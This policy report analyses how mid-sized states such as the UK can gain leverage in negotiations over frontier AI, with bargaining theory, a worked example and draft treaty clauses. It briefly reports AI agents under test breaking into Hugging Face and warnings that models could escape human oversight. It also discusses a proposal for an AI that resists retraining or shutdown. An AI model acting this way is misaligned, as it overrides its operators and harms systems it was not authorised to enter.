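# How mid-sized states such as the UK bargain over the governance of frontier AI

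## Who negotiates over frontier AI, and what gives a state leverage

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, but people use them everywhere, and the harms that worry governments (cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, systems that escape their operators' control) can cross borders. Governments without a frontier developer of their own therefore want some influence over how developers test these models, when they release them and whether development should at some point slow down. These governments can rarely dictate such decisions, so they have to bargain over them.

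On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an agreement on AI safety called the Manchester Compact, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). US president Donald Trump, whose consent matters most, has shown no interest in such an agreement. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

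Developers are parties to the negotiations alongside states. They hold the models, the test results and most of the engineers, and they decide from week to week what to release. Two days before he gave evidence to MPs, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. These companies do not entirely share their government's view. On the day of Burnham's evidence, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Britain therefore faces at least two parties on the American side, the government and the developers, and one may accept a request that the other refuses.

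How much influence companies have is disputed. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the deciding role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments, even in forums that include companies and campaign groups. This seems true of the wording of declarations, but it is less true of access to models before their release, which the UK currently gets only because developers agree to give it.

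### Frontier developers and mid-sized states

A law that uses the term "frontier AI" has to specify which models it covers. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute on the transparency of frontier developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations). Such a threshold is fairly easy to check, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations and the best models improve. This is why the general definition ties the frontier to a date.

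In this report, a mid-sized state is an advanced or influential economy that does not host the leading frontier developers. The literature usually calls such states "middle powers", though scholars of international relations have never agreed on what that means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists material and military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions and the way a country describes itself among the usual criteria. The UK fits the group badly on military strength, because it is a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

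Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, applies it to the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong test because it excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers, and Brazil and Chile, which are ahead of several G7 members in legislating. They instead define the term by a state's place in the AI economy. Such a state hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate the creation of models, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them. This definition is more useful for studying bargaining because it is based on what a state can and cannot do to a developer.

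It still leaves some states hard to classify. Schwab and colleagues name France, home of Mistral AI, and Canada, home of Cohere. Both companies train and release general-purpose models, but as of 30 July 2026, outside estimates put the number of operations used to train those models below California's threshold. The UK is also hard to classify, because one of the world's leading laboratories is based in London but its owner is in California.

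### Where the models and the compute are

There is little disagreement about where the models come from. According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models and are beyond the UK's legal reach. This holds for closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service, and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models. These are cheap and easy to adopt, and very hard to control once published, so the MPs expect systems from abroad to spread widely through the British economy.

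Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is harder to count because companies keep much of the information confidential. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) placed about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and about 15 per cent in China as of March 2025. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, by the paper's own estimate, and companies have built a great deal more since. The figures are best read as a rough ranking, with the United States far ahead, China second and all other countries sharing the rest.

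The available 2026 figure for the UK is the £45 billion that private investors have committed to British data centres since July 2024, according to the law-firm briefing in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. This includes promised as well as finished data centres of every kind, and much of the money comes from the big cloud companies. A data centre on British soil gives the government planning and safety powers over the site, but not, by itself, a say over what the owner trains there or a claim on the machines.

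### What the UK holds

The asset British ministers mention most is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. WSOC-TV reported that its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies around $80 million for AISI. More money is coming, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives only a combined figure of £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that AISI had again had access to major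 American models before their release.

Developers give that access voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A company that dislikes the UK's negotiating position could stop sharing without breaking any law.

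Google DeepMind is the second asset. Its founders set up DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The laboratory gives the UK a concentration of people who know how to build frontier systems, and the prime minister can speak directly to its chair. However, its parent company answers to American law and shareholders, and can decide where to train the next large model.

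Beyond DeepMind, the UK has a wider pool of research talent in universities, companies and government, which Ritchie and colleagues rate highly in both AI governance and AI development. But they say the UK lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the market that lets the European Union shape products, and China's economic weight and technological dynamism. They credit Britain with persuading both the United States and China to sign a declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, but still judge its international leverage to be limited.

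Britain can also convene technology leaders. On 4 December 2026, the major AI companies gathered in the UK as the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy conferences, published principles for responsible AI development. According to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026), it was the second time in three months that King Charles had brought technology leaders to the country. Attending requires little of a company, though, and a set of principles is much less than a concession.

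As of early December 2026, the UK has no statute on frontier AI. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative plans, listed 37 bills but no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. On 30 November, MPs asked Burnham, who took office in July, about a dedicated AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come first, and Business Quarter found no timetable for domestic legislation.

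The nearest thing is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed when Burnham spoke. The government has added a clause on AI to it, but commentators disagree about its reach. Miller, who heads a firm that monitors AI agents, describes it in the opinion piece *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after someone has lost oversight or control of an agent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Even on Smith's reading, it would be one clause in a law about network security, and Burnham told MPs that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

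The UK is not unusual in this. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

### Where the talking happens

These negotiations have no single forum. Natorski cites a UN advisory body that counted hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles but found no comprehensive framework among them, and found that only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones. The main forums do the following.

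- The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, bring governments and companies together to issue declarations that bind nobody.
- The network of national testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lets government testers compare methods for evaluating models.
- The United Nations gives every member state a voice and adopts broad texts without legal force, such as the Global Digital Compact of 2024.
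- The G7, a club of rich democracies, wrote voluntary guidance for developers of the most advanced systems through its Hiroshima Process in 2023.
- The G20 seats the United States, China and a number of mid-sized states together, and its yearly presidency lets one member set the agenda.
- The US–China dialogue on AI, which the two governments announced in September 2026, has no seat for a third country.

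### Leverage and the no-deal alternative

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by changing what it gains from agreeing or loses by refusing. A state can take part in negotiations without having any. Analysing leverage starts with what each party would have if the talks failed. Negotiation scholars call this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, a phrase from Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981), shortened here to "no-deal alternative". A party with a good no-deal alternative can wait or walk out, while one with a poor alternative will accept much less than it wanted.

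Without an agreement on frontier AI, American developers continue to operate under American rules, and the US government keeps what it regards as a lead over China. The UK's position without a deal is rather bleak, because it continues to buy models whose safety it can examine only by invitation. In a speech reported by ITPro, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that much of the technology that will shape the British economy, public services and national security comes from abroad, and that a state that cannot control it leaves its citizens without control as well.

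A government can influence the other side's choice by threatening to make refusal worse, for example by closing a market to developers who will not accept tests, or by offering to make agreement better, for example by giving developers who sign access to expert testers. A successful threat places little burden on the government because it does not have to be carried out. If the threat fails, the government must either impose a punishment that hurts both sides or be seen to back down. With an offer, the government has to provide what it promised only if the other side accepts.

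Another weakness of threats is that the other side may not believe them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. The other side has reason to expect a negotiator to back down if that is still possible, so a negotiator who visibly rules it out leaves the decision to them. A law that takes effect on a fixed date unless the parties reach agreement is one way to do this. Narayan also said that the government would legislate wherever necessary, but such a statement does not bind it in this way. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the measures he announced contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Burnham's decision to put international principles ahead of national law has the same drawback,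 since no British rule will automatically take effect if the G20 fails to agree. His approach has some merit, though, because a state that binds itself must live with the result if the other side still refuses, and a smaller economy has more to fear from that.

The side that would lose less if a relationship ended has more leverage in it. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s Germany was taking more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only one or two percent of Germany's imports. Both countries gained from the trade, but losing it would have been a disaster for Bulgaria and only a nuisance for Germany. Hirschman attributed Germany's power to that difference. In AI, the corresponding comparison is between what a developer would lose without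 British customers, staff and testers and what Britain would lose without the developer's models.

The initial harm from losing access to a model overstates the lasting harm, because people adjust. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it changes its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has adapted as far as it can. Suppose an American developer withheld its newest model from the UK for a year. British firms would be disrupted immediately, but some would switch to a rival American model and others to a Chinese open-weight one, so the lasting damage might be modest. Switching to the Chinese model would make the UK less dependent on the American developer, but it would also leave firms relying on a model that nobody can recall, which is one of the dangers the UK is negotiating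 to limit.

Governments also have to get an agreement accepted at home. Robert Putnam's article "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988) treats every international negotiation as two games, one with the foreign government and one with the legislature, parties and interest groups that must approve the deal. The fewer agreements those domestic groups would accept, the more convincingly a negotiator can say that a concession is impossible, but the more likely it is that no agreement could be ratified by both countries. An American president who wants to refuse can point to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Burnham can point to MPs and peers who want tougher rules than he has proposed, but their demands are mostly for domestic law, and he has so far managed to put them off.

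### A worked example

A numerical example shows how the no-deal alternative affects what each party gets. Two parties can divide 10 units of value, but only if they agree. Without a deal, the stronger party has 6 units from other sources and the weaker has 1, so an agreement creates a surplus of 3. If they share the surplus equally, as John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem implies in a simple case like this, each gets its no-deal value plus 1.5, which leaves the stronger party with 7.5 and the weaker with 2.5.

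The weaker party can improve its share in two ways. If it raises its own no-deal value from 1 to 3, the surplus falls to 1, each side receives 0.5 on top of its no-deal value, and the stronger party ends up with 6.5 and the weaker with 3.5. If it instead cuts the stronger party's no-deal value from 6 to 4, the surplus rises to 5, each side receives 2.5 on top, and the split is the same. With a total of T, the weaker party receives (T + its own no-deal value − the other's no-deal value) ÷ 2. So when T stays the same, only the gap between the two no-deal values matters, and narrowing it by 2 units gains the weaker party 1 unit, whichever value changes.

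The table adds some variations. In each pair the stronger party comes first.

| Situation | No-deal values | Total | Surplus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 and 1 | 10 | 3 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| Weaker party improves its own alternative | 6 and 3 | 10 | 1 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| Weaker party worsens the other's alternative | 4 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| The same, at a cost to itself of 1 | 4 and 0 | 10 | 6 | 7 and 3 |
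| The same, at a cost to itself of 2 | 4 and −1 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| Weaker party brings 2 extra units to the deal | 6 and 1 | 12 | 5 | 8.5 and 3.5 |
| Weaker party gives the other those 2 units in advance | 8 and 1 | 12 | 3 | 9.5 and 2.5 |

Improving one's own position and worsening the other's give the same result only if the parties agree. If talks collapse, the party that built itself a better alternative still has 3 units, while the party that relied on a threat has 1. But a surplus of 1 leaves little room for error, and a small misjudgement or a modest cost of negotiating could wipe it out. Proposals to build up British AI are proposals to raise the UK's own no-deal value. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* includes comments from Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thinks Britain has a real chance of gaining leverage if it works with open-weight models and massively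 expands its data centres. He may be right, but this would take years, and the summit is in November 2027.

A threat that would hurt the party making it as much as its target gains that party nothing, as the row with a cost of 2 shows. Doubt about whether a threat would be carried out also reduces its benefit. If the weaker party could take away 2 units without hurting itself, but the stronger party thinks there is only an even chance that it would, the stronger party will value no deal at 5. The split is then 7 and 3, and the weaker party gets half the benefit it would get if the threat were certain to be carried out.

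An offer can do as well for the weaker party as a threat, and the stronger party also gains, getting 8.5 units instead of 7.5. But an offer works only while the benefit depends on the deal. Burnham has opened AISI's expertise to other countries and offered it to developers for evaluating their models. 10 Downing Street attached no condition to either offer in its announcement. There may be good reasons for that, since other governments may trust a generous tester more, and extra testing makes everyone somewhat safer. However, help that the others receive whether or not they sign is part of their no-deal alternative.

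The example leaves out a great deal. It has only two parties, whereas the G20 has about twenty members and the developers are also parties. Each side knows the other's numbers, but real negotiators have to guess them, and each has reason to exaggerate its own. The equal split is also an assumption. In models where delay hurts the parties, the more patient one usually gets more than half of the surplus, and Burnham has already conceded that the world cannot wait for the November 2027 summit to act. The UK and the United States are also negotiating over trade and defence, so either may respond to a move on AI in those negotiations. Finally, the parties may not keep the agreement.

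The most serious omission is that protection from an AI system that escapes control can't be divided between the two sides the way units of value can, because either everybody gets it or nobody does. In its letter to the prime minister, quoted in Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that its staff believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. If that is correct, the United States would fare worse without a deal than Washington supposes, and good evidence could shift the American position much as a threat would, without causing resentment. But the evidence has to convince people who would rather not believe it, and AISI's own uncertainty gives them a respectable reason to wait.

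### Four tests of leverage

It follows that a long list of national strengths says little about bargaining power. Each asset has to pass four tests.

1. What would using it cost the other side? This is Hirschman's comparison, measured after the other side has adapted, as Keohane and Nye would insist.
2. What would using it cost the holder? The gain comes from the difference between the two costs, so a measure that hurts both equally is worthless as a threat however much it hurts.
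3. Would the holder really use it? Here Schelling's commitments count, along with Putnam's domestic politics: a government that its own voters, firms or ministers would stop is not a credible one.
4. How long does the asset keep its value? A rival can copy a skill, a company can move its staff, and a customer can find another supplier. Some assets also lose their value through use, because the target then takes care never to depend on them again.

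Google DeepMind shows how an impressive asset can give a state little leverage. If ministers told Google that its London laboratory could continue frontier research only if the company accepted independent tests of every model, Google could move the work to California. It would suffer disruption and lose some researchers who did not want to leave London, but it would recover. The UK would risk losing the concentration of talent that makes it worth consulting. A government that has courted data-centre investors and postponed its own AI bill would also struggle to convince Google that it would carry out the threat, and each project that moved abroad would weaken the next one. DeepMind is probably more useful to British negotiators as a source of knowledge about what frontier developers can do, and of early warning about what they are about to do, than as a target for threats.

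## Deciding what to ask for

A government can apply the four tests only once it knows what it wants, because an asset that would win better access to a model may be useless for slowing its development. Britain has not settled what it wants. Burnham has named four guardrails, but few people know what form the Manchester Compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. Some people who advise mid-sized states want to change how companies develop frontier AI, while others would settle for information about it, reliable supplies of it, or promises about how the United States will use it. A government can't simply pursue all these aims, because each would use up some of the same goodwill in Washington.

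### Changing how companies develop frontier AI

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want mid-sized states to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that a country outside the race to build it cannot win and has no say over how carefully the leaders proceed. If a leader loses control of a system, the harm reaches everyone, and if it keeps control, it may become so powerful that other countries stay independent only with its permission. Better access to the models would not protect a mid-sized state from either outcome.

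One proposal is a binding agreement that could start without the United States or China. It would take effect only once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and of its population, so that the first countries to sign would not provoke a superpower while they were still weak. Members would restrict AI-related trade with countries that stayed outside a system for verifying AI development. They would increase the pressure in steps announced in advance, up to economic isolation and, in extreme cases, a claimed right of self-defence. The hope is that one superpower eventually joins and the other then has too much to lose by staying out. The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, the UK and Japan together produce more than a fifth of world output but have only about 8 per cent of the world's people, so India or several other populous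 countries would have to join.

Parts of this have support in Westminster. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. That month, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called on the UK to lead talks on an international ban on superintelligence and to outlaw its pursuit at home, with AISI as the regulator. However, a ban is easier to support than a trade confrontation with an ally.

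Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that mid-sized states should give up on influencing AI development. He thinks foreign rules could shape American technology only while few politicians were paying attention. Officials negotiated the details quietly, companies got used to complying, and by the time anyone objected, the rules were hard to remove. AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule becomes a burden, a developer can ask the US government for support, and European governments have to fear retaliation. Leicht sees no way Washington would let another country dictate what it does on AI. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for being honest about how much force the objective would require, but he thinks governments would never accept it, because it has no stopping point short of full confrontation and each member would gain a great deal by defecting.

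He also argues that the attempt does harm. American opponents of safety rules already call them European or internationalist imports, and each foreign effort to constrain American companies makes that charge more believable. At home, campaigners who ask ministers to use scarce influence for the whole world's benefit lose credibility on questions where ministers might have listened, such as defences against criminals who use AI.

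Recent history mostly supports Leicht on the first point. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI to be in operation by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, this was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders signed a call for control of frontier AI a year later, but that on verification they only asked UN members to explore a possible institution. The United States, China and Britain did not sign.

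Supporters of the objective can think it worth attempting even if the odds are poor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. An attempt with a one in a hundred chance of removing that risk would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which for a population of 69 million is equivalent to saving 69,000 lives.

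This makes Leicht's claim about harm more important than his claim about futility. Suppose the attempt caused a backlash that made an American safety law five percentage points less likely, and that the law would have cut the risk from 10 to 8 per cent. The backlash would add 0.1 points of risk and cancel the gain. Apart from the 10 per cent, these numbers are invented. Leicht gives good reasons to expect a backlash but little evidence of its size, and nobody seems to have measured it.

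### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants the same result as ControlAI but would begin with the superpowers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute, modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The 10^24 limit is far below the frontier, since developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

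The United States and China would form an Executive Council that governs the treaty by unanimous vote. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The remaining states could sign the treaty but would have no veto over changes to it. So even a mid-sized state that expects the superpowers to write the rules has a reason to acquire leverage beforehand, because that leverage could decide whether it gets a seat.

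The main objection is that neither superpower wants such a treaty, as Scher and colleagues admit. They reply that political will can appear quickly after a crisis, and that governments can take smaller steps until then. The United States and China could, for example, open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Their new AI dialogue could lead to such steps, but it is far from a limit on training.

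Critics also worry that countries outside the treaty would overtake those inside it. MIRI answers that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter such attempts. This is fairly convincing if the coalition includes both superpowers, but much less so if it includes neither.

### Getting information and access for testers

The British government has so far asked for much less. In September Burnham told the UN that Britain would seek a single set of global principles and standards to secure transparency and access, as diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. Narayan explained in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that access lets government testers find weaknesses in a model, which the developer can fix before many people use it. Allowing such testing is a small burden for a developer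 and does not require Trump to believe that AI is dangerous. It also gives British officials evidence that they could later use to ask for more.

However, Britain's early access to frontier models depends on both the developers and the US government, and either can end it. In September, The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Trump administration had also blocked American laboratories from giving AISI early access, and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

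Access alone also doesn't prevent harm. AISI told the prime minister in a letter that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A tester who finds a danger that nobody knows how to fix can only report it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee then asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

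Supporters of the government's approach can reply that Britain did regain access, and that a country with skilled testers is better placed to demand binding rules later. Both points are reasonable, but the October reversal does not show that Britain could regain access if Washington were determined to keep it out.

### Buying frontier AI and building defences

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that mid-sized states should treat frontier AI as a vital import. His reasons are that firms with weaker models will lose to competitors with better ones, that officials will struggle to keep up with AI-generated filings and legal challenges, and that a country needs AI about as good as its attackers have. He thinks building a national rival to the American models would be a mistake, because the leaders are expanding their data centres too fast for anyone else to catch up. Such a project would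 fail slowly, and ministers would put off other measures while they waited for it.

He recommends agreements between governments and developers that guarantee supply to both the state and private firms. The agreements should allow customers to switch between models and should draw on data centres in several places, with a few secure domestic facilities for national security work. The US government strengthened this argument in mid-2026 when it cut off access to Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* a "major panic" among writers on AI outside the United States.

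The other half of Leicht's programme is resilience. Criminals will see rich countries with weak defences as good targets, and a government that cannot regulate the models can still pay for better cyber security and protection against biological attacks. It also has to plan for lost income. If AI replaces workers, the United States can tax American developers and redistribute the money, but a mid-sized state may lose both the jobs and the tax revenue to other countries.

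Scher and colleagues argue, however, that defence may not be able to keep up. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may continue to take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. No amount of cyber security would protect Britain from a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control. Importing more frontier AI also means Britain would be harmed more by losing access to it, which gives the supplier the kind of power Hirschman described.

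Leicht answers that only a strong country will ever have a chance of influencing development. In the worked example's terms, he wants to raise the state's own no-deal value, which helps even if every negotiation fails. That is the best argument for his approach, and most of the measures would be worth having under any of the other objectives, but neither point means a government should stop asking for anything else.

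What a mid-sized state should ask for also depends on American strategy. Leicht's earlier commentary, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), distinguished a world where the superpowers sell AI widely, like oil, from one where they guard it like a weapon. A mid-sized state mainly needs money in the first world, but in the second it has to be hard to replace and trusted with secrets. The Fable 5 episode suggests that a prudent government should prepare for the second world too.

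### Helping the United States in return for commitments

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and fears that the United States could then dominate every other country. His plan for American allies relies on the United States needing their help to stay ahead of China. They would supply chips, sites for data centres and diplomatic support. In return, they would demand frontier models for their firms on the same commercial terms as American firms get, and comparable access for their armed forces.

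So far this resembles Leicht's import agreements, but Davidson also thinks allies should be willing to turn to China if Washington refused them access, because he sees no other alternative that would give them any bargaining power. He would also have them demand that superintelligence, once it exists, refuse to help the United States or anyone else crush them. Under these terms, the United States could still become far richer than its allies but could not use its AI to take away their independence.

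Davidson raises the main objection himself. The commitment would bind the United States only if Americans could not undo it by retraining the system, switching it off or building a stronger one. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which voters might well regard as insane. Checking the commitment would also be very hard. Inspectors would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to change it, and they could not determine that from the records of how a developer trained the system.

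The threat is weak for Britain in particular, because a government that relies on the United States for intelligence and defence would struggle to convince anyone that it would switch sides. The threat therefore fails the third test of leverage. People who fear superintelligence would add that the plan helps one side to race faster. Davidson concedes that alerting mid-sized states to the stakes could bring superintelligence sooner.

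He replies that allies can start with smaller requests. They could ask to see the specifications that set out how the AI models used by the US government should behave. They could also argue that military AI should obey international law. He wants them to begin now because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. These requests are the most practical part of the plan, since Washington could grant them without permanently giving up power and Britain could make them without threatening to side with China.

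### What the disagreement depends on

People disagree about what to ask for partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI development is. A good supply contract is almost irrelevant to someone who thinks a training run in California could kill everyone, while someone who mainly fears fraud, unemployment or dependence will think a treaty that stops training gives up a great deal for too little. But even people who worry about catastrophe can disagree about what to do, and Leicht argues that they would reduce more risk by spending their time and money on resilience and national strategy.

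Britain's requests should also depend on timing. AISI said in its letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". If the critical period comes before 2028, Britain has no time to build many data centres or negotiate a complicated treaty, and should ask for things that developers can do within weeks. If it comes later, Leicht's patience is more sensible.

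But delay would make a limit on training harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to lower the size threshold for the clusters they watch by the same factor. A threshold of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than one chip, and no inspectorate could watch every chip in the world. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial.

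The outcome then depends on whether anyone can persuade the US government to change its position. In its AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations". But Americans have also been asking their government for rules. In May 2026 a coalition that included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked the president to require safety tests before frontier models are released, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

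Industry leaders have also called for oversight. In the summer Hassabis proposed a testing body funded by developers and backed by the US government, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the idea, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. In September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that has no formal means of enforcement.

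These are American demands for American rules, so they are consistent with Leicht's claim that foreigners cannot dictate to Washington. But they suggest a less ambitious approach that he underrates. A mid-sized state can support a rule that part of Trump's coalition and most of the leading companies already favour, and ask for its own testers to take part. The danger is that Washington creates the testing body and keeps everyone else out.

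### Turning an objective into a demand

Before negotiations start, a government should turn an objective such as "Humans must stay in control of AI" into a demand that specifies who must do what, by when, how others will verify it, and what happens if they fail to do it. It should also decide on the minimum text worth signing, which is the weakest wording that would leave it better off than its no-deal alternative, even after allowing for the pressure it loses once the talks end and everyone declares success. The five levels below run from the least to the most demanding, and the sample clauses are illustrative, not quoted from any draft.

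The lowest level is incident reports.

> A developer shall notify the designated authority of every participating state within 24 hours of discovering that a frontier model has entered a computer system without permission or acted outside its operators' control.

The time limit matches the one in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require British organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street. Developers bear most of the burden, chiefly embarrassment and legal risk, while governments need an office that can understand the reports and keep them confidential. Compliance is hard to check because the developer may be the only party that knows about an incident. Authorities can compare its reports with those of victims, cloud companies and whistleblowers, and penalise it for hiding an incident.

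At a minimum, the text needs a deadline for reporting, a named recipient and a shared definition of an incident. Without the definition, each developer decides what counts as an incident. Incident reporting is probably the easiest demand to win. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed compatible incident reporting as part of a practical starting point for cooperation. In October 2026, around 400 scientists asked for an international registry of serious security incidents, CNA reported.

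The next level is testing before release.

> A developer shall give the testing institutes of participating states full access to a frontier model at least 30 days before releasing it or using it widely inside the company.

Governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 that both should have a role in testing models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, but they did not make this a duty. Hassabis's plan would have laboratories share models "up to 30 days" before release, so a company that handed over its model the day before could claim to have complied. Replacing "up to" with "at least" closes that gap. The words about use inside the company matter because a developer could use a model to build its successor long before releasing that model to customers.

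Pre-release testing brings delay and the risk of leaks for developers, and governments have to pay for testers and compute. A testing institute can easily tell whether it received a model before the public did, but it is harder to tell whether the company released the same version or was already using the model internally. After the events of October, Britain should ask for at least a duty on developers and a written promise from the US government not to block them. Another invitation to test would add little to what AISI already has.

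Common technical standards come third.

> Participating states shall measure dangerous capabilities by the methods in Annex A, accept one another's results and revise the methods every six months.

AISI is due to publish proposals for standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Britain and Canada have agreed to work on compatible standards and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to their joint statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A large developer may save money if one test replaces several. Governments pay to draft the standards, and those whose methods aren't adopted have to change their rules. Two institutes can check each other's work by testing the same model separately and comparing the results.

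A standard is worth signing only if a model can fail it. If a company can comply by describing its own safety procedures, compliance mostly shows that the company has written some down. The minimum a state asks for should also include regular revision of the tests, because developers learn what the tests contain and the tests become too easy as models improve.

Independent verification with consequences demands considerably more.

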